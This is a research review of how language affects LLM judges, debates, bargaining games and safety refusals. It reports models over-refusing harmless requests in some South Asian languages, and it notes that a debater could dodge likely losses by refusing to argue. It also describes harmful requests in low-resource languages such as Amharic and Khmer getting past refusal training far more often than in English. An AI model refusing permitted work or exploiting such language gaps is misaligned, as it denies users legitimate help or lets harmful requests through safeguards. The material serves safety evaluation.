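Another possible remedy is to keep the instructions and rubric in English, whatever the language of the material. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) tested this with small models trained to grade answers in English, Spanish and Basque. With English instructions during grading, scores from models trained on English rubrics correlated at 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for models trained on translated rubrics. The reference scores came from GPT-4o, which had written each answer to deserve a particular grade. On a second set of answers, graded by people, the choice of language made little difference to the correlation, and all the trained models did poorly.

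Liu and colleagues tried the remedy with Jev by translating the instructions into the language of the material. Its accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.2% on the multiple-choice answers and from 67.4% to 67.0% when it chose between two responses. Neither difference was statistically significant. But translation made the input 13% to 39% longer, depending on the task, and so more expensive, which is why they recommend English instructions by default.

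Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge*, had models judge whether AI programming agents had met a list of requirements. In a test with 20 tasks, GPT-4o found 42.8% of requirements satisfied when both the requirements and the instructions were in Hindi. When the instructions were in English and the requirements stayed in Hindi, it found 23.2% satisfied. In Arabic, the same change had almost no effect (23.7% and 24.1%).

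Mahmood and colleagues had no human verdicts, so the lower Hindi figure could mean that GPT-4o judged worse or more strictly. GPT-4o found 44.7% of requirements satisfied across all 55 tasks when everything was in English. The all-Hindi figure is much closer to that, which suggests that mixing the languages disrupted the judge. But matching the English result doesn't prove that the judge was accurate, and GPT-4o is an old model.

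English instructions also don't change the language of the answer. Fu and Liu used them in their main experiments, as did Liu and colleagues, so all the flips they measured occurred despite this remedy. On questions of value, English instructions may create a further problem by leading a judge to reason in English. In the experiment with Chinese and English dilemmas, the reasoning language shifted some models' verdicts. A judge could then become more consistent by applying its English standard in every language, whether or not that standard suits the people in the debate.

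Finding out whether a remedy works requires comparing the judge with people who speak the language. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), examines how often researchers do this. It covers 33 papers from the main archive of language-technology research that used AI judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight of them did not compare the judge with human verdicts or known answers in any language, and three of those eight judged text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yoruba. Others made the comparison in only some of their languages. One paper built a judge of dialogue for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English, where a problem was least likely. Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on a single family of models as the judge, so they could not have noticed an error specific to that family. (An intergovernmental safety test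 in ten languages did compare AI judges with human annotators.)

### From short answers to debates

The multiple-choice results apply most directly to the kind of debate Irving and colleagues proposed, which narrows a dispute until the judge has to settle only one short claim. But debate is meant for questions the judge cannot answer alone, and GPT-6.1 probably knew most of the exam answers, so its 97.8% agreement with English may be higher than it would be in a debate.

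Liu and colleagues' other tests are closer to what a debate judge does. In one, the judge checked whether supplied passages supported a sentence, much as a debate judge checks a claim against a quotation. GPT-6.1's accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences, stayed between 72% and 75% in English, German, Spanish, French and Hindi. With that many errors, it could still have judged the same claim differently in different languages. The test can't show whether it did, because it didn't use the same sentences in every language.

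In another test, each judge chose the better of two responses. When the two responses swapped places, GPT-6.1 changed its choice in 5.4% of cases and Qwen in 23.4%. In a debate, one side has to speak first, so a comparison between languages has to keep the speaking order the same or test both orders.

A long debate also gives language more chances to affect the verdict. Suppose a debate has five disputed points and a change of language flips the judge's view of each one 2.2% of the time, GPT-6.1's rate on the exam questions. If the flips are independent, at least one point flips in 1 − 0.978⁵, or about 10.5%, of debates. At Jev's rate of 6.6%, the figure is 29%. The final verdict would change less often than that, since some points don't affect the outcome and a debater may notice a misunderstanding and correct it. But the points in a real debate are likely to be harder to judge than exam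 answers, so each may flip more often.

Scores for whole debates may also depend on how generous the judge is in each language. Lai had an AI judge rate the quality of complete eight-turn debates from 1 to 10. The judges that Zhou and colleagues tested were generous in Arabic and strict in French. If Lai's judge had the same tendency, an Arabic debate could score higher than a French one without containing better arguments.

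The rule for deciding the winner needs testing too, because a burden of proof often contains a negation or an exception. The Korean official might tell the judge that the bridge must not stay open unless the report shows it is safe. A judge that reversed this rule in Korean could summarise both sides accurately and still name the wrong winner. Testing the judge first on a few practice cases with known outcomes, with the rule stated in both languages and in plain and negated forms, would help reveal such an error.

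## Refusals across languages

Language also affects refusals on subjects besides politics. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, but this training works unevenly across languages. A debater might therefore argue a position in Khmer that it would refuse to argue in English, or the reverse. Researchers have mostly measured refusal rates on single requests, so what follows about debates is inferred from those rates.

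### Harmful requests in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models from 2024 on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages, including English, Russian and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. Seven medium-resource languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, each make up between 0.1% and 1%. The six low-resource languages, each below 0.1%, are Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

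| Requests refused | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful: Qwen2.5 7B** | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| **Harmful: Llama 3.1 8B** | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| **Harmful: Gemma 2 9B** | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| **Harmful: average** | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| **Harmless: average** | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

Refusal rates varied widely by model and language within the groups. In Swahili, Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests and Qwen 22.9%. Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese, even though Japanese is a high-resource language. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of the harmful requests and 5.4% of the harmless ones, so its few refusals were unrelated to whether a request was harmful.

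GPT-4o-mini classified replies as refusals or non-refusals. Human reviewers checked 600 of its classifications in the low-resource languages and counted 127 refusals, compared with the model's 146, so the true refusal rates in those languages are probably somewhat lower. They did not check other languages, so we don't know how classification errors affect the gap between the low-resource languages and the rest. Google Translate translated the requests from English, and a request that lost its harmful meaning in translation would not need a refusal. Back-translations were close to the English originals, though slightly less so for the low-resource languages.

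### A weaker signal of harm

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm without this leading to a refusal. The reply looks the same either way. Aziz and colleagues therefore examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages to define a "harmfulness direction", *v*. A request's harmfulness score measures how far its activations, *h*, extend in that direction:

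*v* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

score = *h* · *v*

They calculated *v* from the high-resource languages only and used it to score requests in the others, such as Amharic and Khmer. Harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones. The scores would have been similar if the models had no information about harm in these languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% by guessing. This was true even in some languages where the models rarely refused.

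The harmful requests did, however, score lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6, and harmful requests average 9 in English and 5 in Khmer, while harmless ones average 2 and 1. The Khmer scores still separate the two kinds of request, but the model would not refuse most of the harmful ones because they score too low.

Aziz and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the activations directly. Strengthening the harmfulness signal produced more refusals in low-resource languages, though the signal had to be increased more than in high-resource languages. Removing the signal eliminated most refusals in high-resource languages. These results are better evidence than the scores alone because they show that refusals depend on the signal.

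The contrast in the paper's title is still too sharp, since a weaker signal is itself a difference in how the model represents the request. A repair based on the signal also worked only partly. The researchers trained a classifier to detect harmful requests from the activations, adjusted it with 64 examples in each low-resource language, and strengthened the signal whenever it detected harm. The average refusal rate for harmful requests in these languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, well below the 87.9% in high-resource languages. In Amharic, the classifier detected 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but Qwen still did not refuse most of those after the signal was strengthened.

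The direction may partly reflect topic or style rather than harm, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. The classifier also detected harmful requests from two other collections, but the harmless requests in that test still came from the original one. The results rule out a complete lack of information about harm in these languages, but they don't show that the models understand the requests as well as they do in English.

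### Safety training in English

One possible cause of the gap is that developers do most of their safety training in English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in 12 European languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. The original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 0.6% of harmful requests in English and to about 34% in Slovenian and Latvian.

They then took two sizes of Llama whose refusals other developers had disabled, and trained them to refuse again. One version of each learned from English examples only and another from examples in all 12 languages. In the six languages with the least training text, the results were:

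| Harmful answers after training | English examples only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 70B** | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| **Llama 8B** | 3.3% | 6.0% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The larger model's results support this, especially in Slovenian, where 19.8% of answers were harmful after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. The smaller model's results suggest the opposite, although it often answered in the wrong language after English-only training. The 12-language training also used 12 times as many examples, so the larger model may have benefited from the number of examples as well as the variety of languages. Refusals learned in English can therefore carry over to other languages, but developers have to check each language to find out whether they do.

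### Newer models and the languages in their tests

Some newer models refuse much more consistently. In the same European test, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to no more than 2% of requests in any language. Its refusals were almost always written in English, whatever the language of the request.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested commercial models on 190 harmful requests in nine configurations of English, Chinese and Spanish. Even models released that year differed in how consistently they refused. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from March, refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in every configuration. Mistral Small 4 refused 88.4% when the whole request was in English, but as few as 73.7% in another configuration.

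The GPT-5.4-mini result is compatible with the sharp fall that Aziz and colleagues found. Chinese and Spanish are high-resource languages, and every request in the newer test was at least partly in English. Even the three small models from 2024 refused more than 80% of harmful requests in Chinese and in Spanish.

The safety tests that developers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, have a similar limit. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, with minimal differences between Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a refusal test with several thousand requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian.

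None of the languages in either test is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does not separate its results for harmful and harmless requests by language. The evidence for consistent refusals in these commercial models thus comes from languages in which much weaker models already refused most harmful requests, and little can be inferred from it about Amharic or Khmer.

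### Refusals of harmless requests

Models also refuse harmless requests, and this error is more relevant to most debates. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. Of these, 125 were harmless controls, with questions as simple as the name of Kerala's capital. Overall, the models refused 4% to 9% of the controls, but some combinations of model and language were far worse:

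| Model and language | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B, Punjabi** | 61.6% |
| **Qwen1.5 7B, Hindi** | 33.6% |
| **Mistral 7B, Bengali** | 30.4% |
| **Llama 4, Telugu** | 23.2% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5 are old, small models, and some of their refusals may reflect poor understanding of the language rather than caution. The Yoruba results from Aziz and colleagues are consistent with this, since Qwen2.5 refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones (39.8% versus 43.5%). Lack of training text does not fully explain the refusals, because Hindi has more of it than most of the other languages in IndicSafe and still had the second-highest refusal rate.

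GPT-4o labelled each IndicSafe reply as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Its labels for the harmless prompts agreed moderately well with human labels (kappa = 0.68). But its instructions allowed it to label an appropriate refusal as either "safe" or "refusal", so the refusal counts may be too low, particularly for harmful prompts.

Refusals were much rarer in *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages. Two medical experts reviewed every translation. GPT-4o answered all 400 open-ended questions in English but refused six in Swahili and eight in Zulu (2%). GPT-5.4 refused only two of 3,600 questions across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These figures include only explicit refusals that gave the user no useful information.

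Models that rarely refuse can still give poor answers. When an AI judge scored HealMed answers from ten models, 10.3% of the English answers and 59.7% of the Zulu answers got less than 3 out of 5. GPT-5.4 scored about equally well in higher-resource and lower-resource languages, so the weaker models account for much of this difference. In a Zulu debate between weaker models, poor arguments would probably be more common than refusals.

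### How refusals change a debate's result

Suppose researchers run 100 debates about health policy in English and then repeat them in Swahili. In each debate, one model argues for a proposal and another argues against it. In English, neither model ever refuses, and the "for" side wins 50 debates. In Swahili, one model refuses to argue for 20 of the proposals, including some on drug use and assisted dying. The "for" side had won 16 of those 20 debates in English. The other 80 debates have the same winner in both languages.

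The effect of language then depends on how the researchers treat the 20 refusals:

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | "For" wins in English | "For" wins in Swahili | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leave these proposals out in both languages** | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 0 points |
| **Leave them out in Swahili only** | 50 of 100 (50%) | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | −7.5 points |
| **Count each refusal as a loss** | 50 of 100 (50%) | 34 of 100 (34%) | −16 points |

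The first method correctly shows that language made no difference when both sides argued, but it doesn't show that 16 proposals that won in English had no defender in Swahili. The second method compares different sets of proposals, so it shows a difference between the completed debates even though none of their verdicts flipped. The third measures what a Swahili speaker would experience if a refusal counted as a win for the other side.

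Nobody knows how the 20 missing debates would have ended. If "for" had lost all of them, it would have won 34 of 100, and if it had won all of them, 54. With *w* wins in *N* planned debates, *m* of which are missing, the possible range is:

*w* / *N* ≤ share of wins ≤ (*w* + *m*) / *N*

This range is as wide as the refusal rate, so GPT-4o's 2% refusal rate in Zulu could change the result by at most two percentage points. On political questions, where some models refuse far more often, the range could be wider than the effect of language being studied.

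Even a few missing answers can matter when the effect is small. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned ten empty replies out of 1,710. Counting these as answers instead of missing data would have added 1.0 to 1.5 points to differences of about five points between language configurations.

A refusal can also leave the English debate without one side. A model like those Aziz and colleagues tested might refuse to argue in English for publishing details of a dangerous chemical, but agree to do so in Khmer. The proposal would then lose by default in English but could win in Khmer.

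Refusals affect debates without a judge differently, because they can change which answer has the majority. If five models vote three to two for an answer in English, but two of the three decline to answer in another language, that answer loses two to one without any model changing its position.

Refusals cause a further problem if developers use debate results to train the debaters, as Irving and colleagues proposed. If a refusal counts as a loss, training discourages all refusals, including those that prevent serious harm. If refused debates do not count, a debater can avoid likely losses by refusing to argue the weaker side. Developers would need to distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones in every language they use.

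## The same debates and bargaining games run in different languages

Even when no debater refuses to argue, language can change what the speeches contain and which side wins. No published experiment appears to have had several models hold the same debates in different languages and then compared the verdicts. Lai comes closest, with complete debates in six languages, but nobody judged who won them. Other researchers have compared outcomes across languages in simpler settings, such as debates that a single model scripts and games in which two models bargain or compete.

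### Seventy-one motions in six languages

Lai took 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship, a student competition, and had them machine-translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. Four models debated each motion: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. Two argued for the motion and two against it. Each model spoke twice, so a debate had eight turns: two openings, two rebuttals, two turns of cross-examination and two closings.

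Each model kept its role in all six versions of a motion, so a stronger model getting the easier side could not explain a difference between languages. Lai also asked for five sentences per turn, or four in a closing, so that longer speeches in one language would not distort the comparison. The instructions were in English in every version and told the models to write only in the debate's language.

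All six languages have plenty of training text, so any differences are less likely to come from models understanding a language poorly. But the results may not apply to debates in languages with less training text, such as Khmer or Yoruba.

### Scoring a return to earlier arguments

A debate is more useful to a judge if later speeches add something to the earlier ones. To measure this, Lai had another model, Llama 4 Scout, split every turn into one to four arguments and write down the central claim of each. An embedding model then converted each claim into a long list of numbers. Embedding models give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings, so the similarity of two claims can be calculated from their lists. Lai compared each claim with every claim from earlier turns, kept the highest similarity, and averaged these values over the turn:

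Turn's score = (1/*n*) × Σ (highest similarity between claim *i* and any earlier claim)

Here *n* is the number of claims in the turn. A similarity of 1 means the two lists match perfectly apart from scale. The opening turn has no score because nothing comes before it.

In one English debate, a speaker claimed that "art can be assessed objectively" and a later speaker claimed that it "can be evaluated objectively". The two claims had a similarity of 0.997. A Chinese debate about subscriptions had a less obvious case of repetition. One speaker argued that subscriptions weaken consumers' property rights, and a teammate later argued that replacing ownership with continuous rental takes away people's control over content they have paid for. The similarity was 0.778, and both human annotators considered the later claim a repetition.

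A rebuttal has to return to the claim it attacks, so a high score does not always mean the turn was wasted. The score does not separate answering a point from merely restating it.

Lai calculated the scores with three embedding models. The table shows how far each language's average differed from the English one:

| Difference from English | BGE-M3 | multilingual-E5-large | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|
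| **Arabic** | −0.025 | +0.039 | +0.029 |
| **Spanish** | −0.022 | +0.026 | +0.058 |
| **French** | −0.018 | +0.027 | +0.065 |
| **Russian** | −0.010 | +0.021 | +0.083 |
| **Chinese** | +0.047 | +0.053 | +0.047 |

Only Chinese differs from English in the same direction under all three embedding models. Under LaBSE, Spanish, French and Russian differ from English more than Chinese does, but whether their debates seem more or less repetitive than English ones depends on the model.

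The Chinese gap appeared for all four debaters. Under BGE-M3, it was smallest for GPT-5.5 and largest for Mistral. It also appeared in each of three separate runs of ten motions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance or to one company's model.

### Is the Chinese gap really repetition?

An embedding model may place unrelated Chinese sentences closer together than unrelated English ones. Lai estimated this effect by comparing claims from debates on different motions in the same language. After subtracting the similarity of these unrelated claims, the Chinese gap was +0.015 under BGE-M3, −0.008 under multilingual-E5-large and +0.034 under LaBSE. A correction that also adjusts for how widely the scores vary in each language left a positive gap under all three models.

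As a more direct check, Lai translated the Chinese debates on 30 of the motions into English, extracted the arguments again and compared them with the English debates. The BGE-M3 gap shrank from +0.047 to +0.009. Machine translation itself also affects the scores, so Lai translated the English debates into Chinese and back so that both sets had been machine-translated, and the gap was then +0.014. Most of the original gap therefore comes from the Chinese wording or from how the embedding model handles Chinese, and perhaps a fifth to a third reflects what the debaters argued.

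Human annotators did not clearly find the Chinese debates more repetitive than the English ones. They labelled 200 pairs of claims from the two sets of debates, and the BGE-M3 scores correlated only weakly with their labels (rank correlation 0.195). When the labels are weighted to represent all the debates, an estimated 21.1% of English claims and 17.4% of Chinese claims substantially repeated an earlier one. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

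Lai nevertheless estimates that substantial repetition was 5.3 percentage points more common in Chinese. The estimate pools the annotators' labels from both languages to find how often claims with a given similarity score are repetitions. It then applies those rates to the Chinese debates, which have more high-scoring claims. This method assumes that a high score means the same thing in both languages.

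Another of Lai's checks casts doubt on that assumption. DeepSeek classified 200 pairs from the top tenth of similarity scores, and Lai checked 20 of the classifications by hand. Only 17% of the Chinese pairs were redundant restatements, compared with 40% of the English ones. Multiplying these percentages by the share of each language's claims in the top tenth gives:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
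| **Claims in the top tenth of similarity scores** | 6.3% | 13.7% |
| **Of these, redundant restatements** | 40% | 17% |
| **Highly similar restatements, as a share of all claims** | 2.5% | 2.3% |

On these figures, the Chinese debates had more rebuttals and refinements that stayed close to an earlier point than the English debates, but no more empty restatement among their most similar claims. This result is tentative because one model made the classifications, but it suggests that "repetitive" may be the wrong description of the Chinese debates.

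### Quality, prompting and the missing verdicts

Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not taken part, rated the English and Chinese debates from 1 to 10 without knowing which models had spoken. Debates with higher similarity scores tended to receive lower ratings. A 0.01 increase in similarity was associated with ratings 0.16 points lower for the development of arguments and 0.10 points lower for the quality of the final arguments.

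These figures combine the ordinary debates with a second set, in which an extra instruction required each speaker to introduce at least one new argument, example, mechanism, effect or tradeoff. The instruction lowered similarity and raised ratings, so it may account for much of the link between lower similarity and higher ratings.

It did not close the gap between Chinese and English, because similarity fell by about the same amount in both languages (0.020 and 0.023 under BGE-M3). Four other versions of the prompt, which Lai tested on ten motions, also failed to close it. The improvement in ratings was less even:

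| Change in rating with the extra instruction | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Development of arguments** | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| **Engagement with the other side** | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| **Quality of the final arguments** | +0.76 | +0.27 |

The judge could have produced this pattern if it was less sensitive to improvements in Chinese debates, but not if it was always a little stricter in Chinese. A second judge, preferably human, would therefore have to confirm the result. If it holds, developers who test a better debating prompt only in English may overestimate how much it helps in other languages.

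None of these scores or ratings shows who would have won. If both sides repeat themselves equally, the similarity score rises without giving either an advantage. A rating for the whole debate can also change without favoring either side.

The transcripts could be used for a first test of whether language changes the verdict. A judge could pick the winner of each English debate and its Chinese counterpart, then judge the Chinese debate again in English translation. If translation changed the verdict, the cause would probably be how the judge reads each language. If the verdict stayed the same but differed from the one on the English debate, the cause would more likely be the speeches. The test would need several debates per motion in each language because results can vary between runs. On one motion, the Chinese gap in similarity was 0.102 in the first run but only 0.020 and 0.024 in two repeats.

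### Debates with a winner, scripted by one model

An older experiment did compare winners across languages, but with one model writing both sides. Demidova, Atwany and colleagues (2024), in *John vs. Ahmed*, asked GPT-3.5 and an early version of Gemini to write fictional debates between members of two groups. The prompt said that one side had to win. Each model wrote 20 debates per prompt in English, Russian and Arabic, and these are the winners for two of the political conflicts:

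| Conflict and model | English | Russian | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Israeli–Palestinian, GPT-3.5** | Israeli, 80% | Israeli, 60% | Palestinian, 60% |
| **Israeli–Palestinian, Gemini** | Israeli, 70% | Palestinian, 60% | Palestinian, 75% |
| **Russian–Ukrainian, GPT-3.5** | Ukrainian, 100% | Ukrainian, 70% | Ukrainian, 95% |
| **Russian–Ukrainian, Gemini** | Ukrainian, 95% | Ukrainian, 100% | Ukrainian, 95% |

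(The paper's text says that the Russian side won every English debate by GPT-3.5, but its table attributes those wins to the Ukrainian side.)

Demidova and colleagues conclude that the models tend to favour speakers of the prompt's language. The Arabic results for the Israeli–Palestinian debates fit this, since both models had the Israeli side win most of the debates in English and the Palestinian side most of those in Arabic. The Russian results do not fit, because the Ukrainian side won most of the debates in Russian too. Some of the percentages are also close to chance. A fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time.

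The order in which the groups were named may explain some of the other results. In Gemini's English debates between members of different cultures, the culture listed second in the paper's table won the majority in all ten pairings. In its Arabic debates about immigration, the group listed second won the majority in all 15. If the prompts named the groups in the same order, the model may have tended to favor the second speaker. Swapping the names would have tested this. If this tendency is stronger in some languages than in others, it can look like a preference for one culture.

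Even without that problem, these were short stories that had to end with a winner. One model decided what both sides said and who won, so neither side had an opponent that could exploit its mistakes.

### Changing a model's mind in another language

In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2024) used a separate copy of the model as the judge. The judge rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10, then rated it again after reading a four-turn debate between two other copies, one arguing for the statement and one against. Most of the statements came from a popular political test. The researchers added conspiracy theories and some nonsense claims, such as that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

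The debates were run in English, and some were repeated in other languages. GPT-4 and Mistral Large debated in Arabic and Chinese, the Arabic-focused model Jais in Arabic, and the Chinese model Qwen in Chinese. All four models are now old. Language affected some ratings even before any debate. GPT-4, for example, was more conservative on social issues in Chinese than in English.

Depending on the model and language, ratings changed by an average of 0.28 to 8.82 points after an ordinary debate. Rennard and colleagues report that the models generally changed their ratings more easily in Chinese and less easily in Arabic. However, they contradict themselves on Qwen, describing it as barely moving in Chinese in the main text but as more changeable in Chinese than in other languages in the appendix.

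A direct test of whether debate brings ratings in different languages closer together would have to compare the gap between them before and after debate. The size of a change is not enough. Suppose a model rates a statement at 6 in English and 2 in Arabic. If debate lowers only the English rating by 4 points, the gap disappears. If it lowers only the Arabic rating by 4 points, the gap doubles.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* recorded models' verdicts on the same dilemmas before and after discussion, but it did not vary the language. GPT-4.1 initially cleared the writer in 79% to 85% of the dilemmas, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 51% to 52%. Running the same dilemmas in other languages would show whether any difference between languages in the opening verdicts remains after discussion.

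### Bargaining in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi

Bargaining games have a clear outcome that does not depend on a judge. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) play each of three games against one another 30 times for every pairing and language, for a total of 360 games of each kind per language and 4,320 overall.

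In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 units, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the buy–sell game, a seller with a minimum price negotiates with a buyer who has a maximum price, 20 units higher. In the exchange game, each player starts with a different mix of two resources and tries to end with as many as possible. The average results were:

| | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
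|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ultimatum: offers accepted** | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| **Ultimatum: opening offer** | 43.3 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 38.0 |
| **Ultimatum: proposer's payoff** | 62.1 | 58.6 | 59.4 | 63.3 |
| **Buy–sell: seller's gain, out of 20** | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| **Exchange: resources traded** | 16.1 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 |

Acceptance was significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and the models' opening offers were lowest in Punjabi. But no player's average payoff differed significantly between English and any other language in any of the three games.

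The comparison with English has a weakness, because the prompts for the other languages told each model that it spoke and bargained only in that language, while the English prompts had no such instruction. The instruction could explain why Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi all produced more trading in the exchange game, by almost the same amount, and longer negotiations in the ultimatum game. The low Punjabi offers are the best evidence in the experiment that the choice of language matters. The instruction cannot explain them, because the Gujarati and Hindi prompts contained it too. Punjabi offers also remained the lowest both when the researchers reworded the instruction and when they wrote it in the language itself.

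The models traded more in Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi without reaching better deals. The two players' payoffs add up to 60 units in every language, so trading moved resources around without creating any. Sinha and colleagues nonetheless describe the extra trading as richer exploration in a cooperative game.

As with refusals in debates, missing games complicate the buy–sell results. Agreement looks slightly more common in Punjabi (99.4%) than in English (97.1%), but these rates cover only 308 of the 360 Punjabi games and 350 of the 360 English ones. If every missing game had ended without a deal, English would have the higher rate, at 94.4% compared with 85.0% in Punjabi.

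Some models also changed more than the average across models. As a seller in English, GPT-4o gained 19.1 to 20.0 units depending on its opponent, almost everything available, while GPT-3.5 gained less than one. In Gujarati, GPT-4o's gain fell to between 13.3 and 16.5. The choice of model therefore mattered far more than the language, but a user selling through GPT-4o would still have received a noticeably lower price in Gujarati.

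### Cooperation, with and without conversation

Debaters talk to each other, so it matters whether talking makes the effect of language larger or smaller. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, comparing games where the players exchanged a message before each choice with games where they chose without talking.

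One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player receives a lower penalty by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Without messages between players, Llama's penalties were lower in Vietnamese than in Arabic or English. Messages reduced its penalties in Arabic and in most English versions but increased them in Vietnamese, where they remained the lowest, so messages seem to have narrowed the difference between languages for Llama. For GPT-4o, messages slightly increased penalties in all three languages.

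The other game, the battle of the sexes, rewards two players for making the same choice, though each prefers a different one. Llama's pattern in this game was roughly the opposite. Messages helped coordination or made no difference in Vietnamese, but often slightly hurt it in English and Arabic. The confidence intervals were wide, so this reversal is uncertain. Buscemi and colleagues therefore offer no general rule about whether discussion reduces the effect of language.

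Models also don't seem to be reliably more cooperative in any one language. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), several players decided whether to contribute to a common fund that grew and was then shared. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60%, then collapsed faster in Vietnamese than in English. The prisoner's dilemma results had suggested more cooperation in Vietnamese than in English. The two experiments used different games and mostly different models, and the common fund experiment had only six to ten runs per model, so either language difference may be specific to its setting.

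In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games. Five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20, played against copies of themselves in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and could not exchange messages. The researchers also multiplied all the penalties by the same number, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This should not affect a player that cares only about its penalty, because each choice is still as good or bad relative to the others.

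Cooperation still changed with the size of the numbers, and how it changed depended strongly on the language. A comparison between two languages at one scale may therefore not hold at another. A debate about a budget could have a similar problem if one language version used thousands and another used millions.

The Arabic and Chinese prompts also contained an error. They described the outcomes as penalties but told the models to maximise their reward, while the other versions told them to minimise penalties. Han and colleagues kept the wording so that their results would be comparable with earlier work, and they treat the five versions as different prompts rather than translations of one. Any difference between English and Arabic or Chinese may come from this error. Buscemi and colleagues used the same software, so their Arabic prompts may have had a similar error, although native speakers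 reviewed their translations.

### One model playing itself in two languages

In these games, both players used the same language. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) instead had two copies of a model compete in different languages. One copy might receive the rules and board state of a tic-tac-toe game in German, while the other receives them in English. The copies have the same abilities, so neither should win more often because of its language.

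They tested small versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 in six games and eight languages, with translations that native speakers had checked. Each language played 400 games against every other from each side of the board, so that the advantage of moving first would cancel out. The result for a pair of languages is:

Margin = (wins − losses) / games

A margin of 1 means that a language won every game, and −1 that it lost every game. The researchers averaged each language's margins against the other seven and subtracted the lowest average from the highest:

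| Gap between best and worst language | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colonel Blotto (dividing troops between battlefields)** | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| **Nim (removing objects from piles)** | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| **Tic-tac-toe** | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| **SimpleTak (connecting a path across a board)** | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
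| **Kuhn poker** | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The largest possible gap is 2, so in Colonel Blotto the language largely determined which copy of Qwen or Ministral won. English was the strongest language overall for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest. Some losses came from invalid moves rather than poor strategy, because a player that failed to correct one lost immediately.

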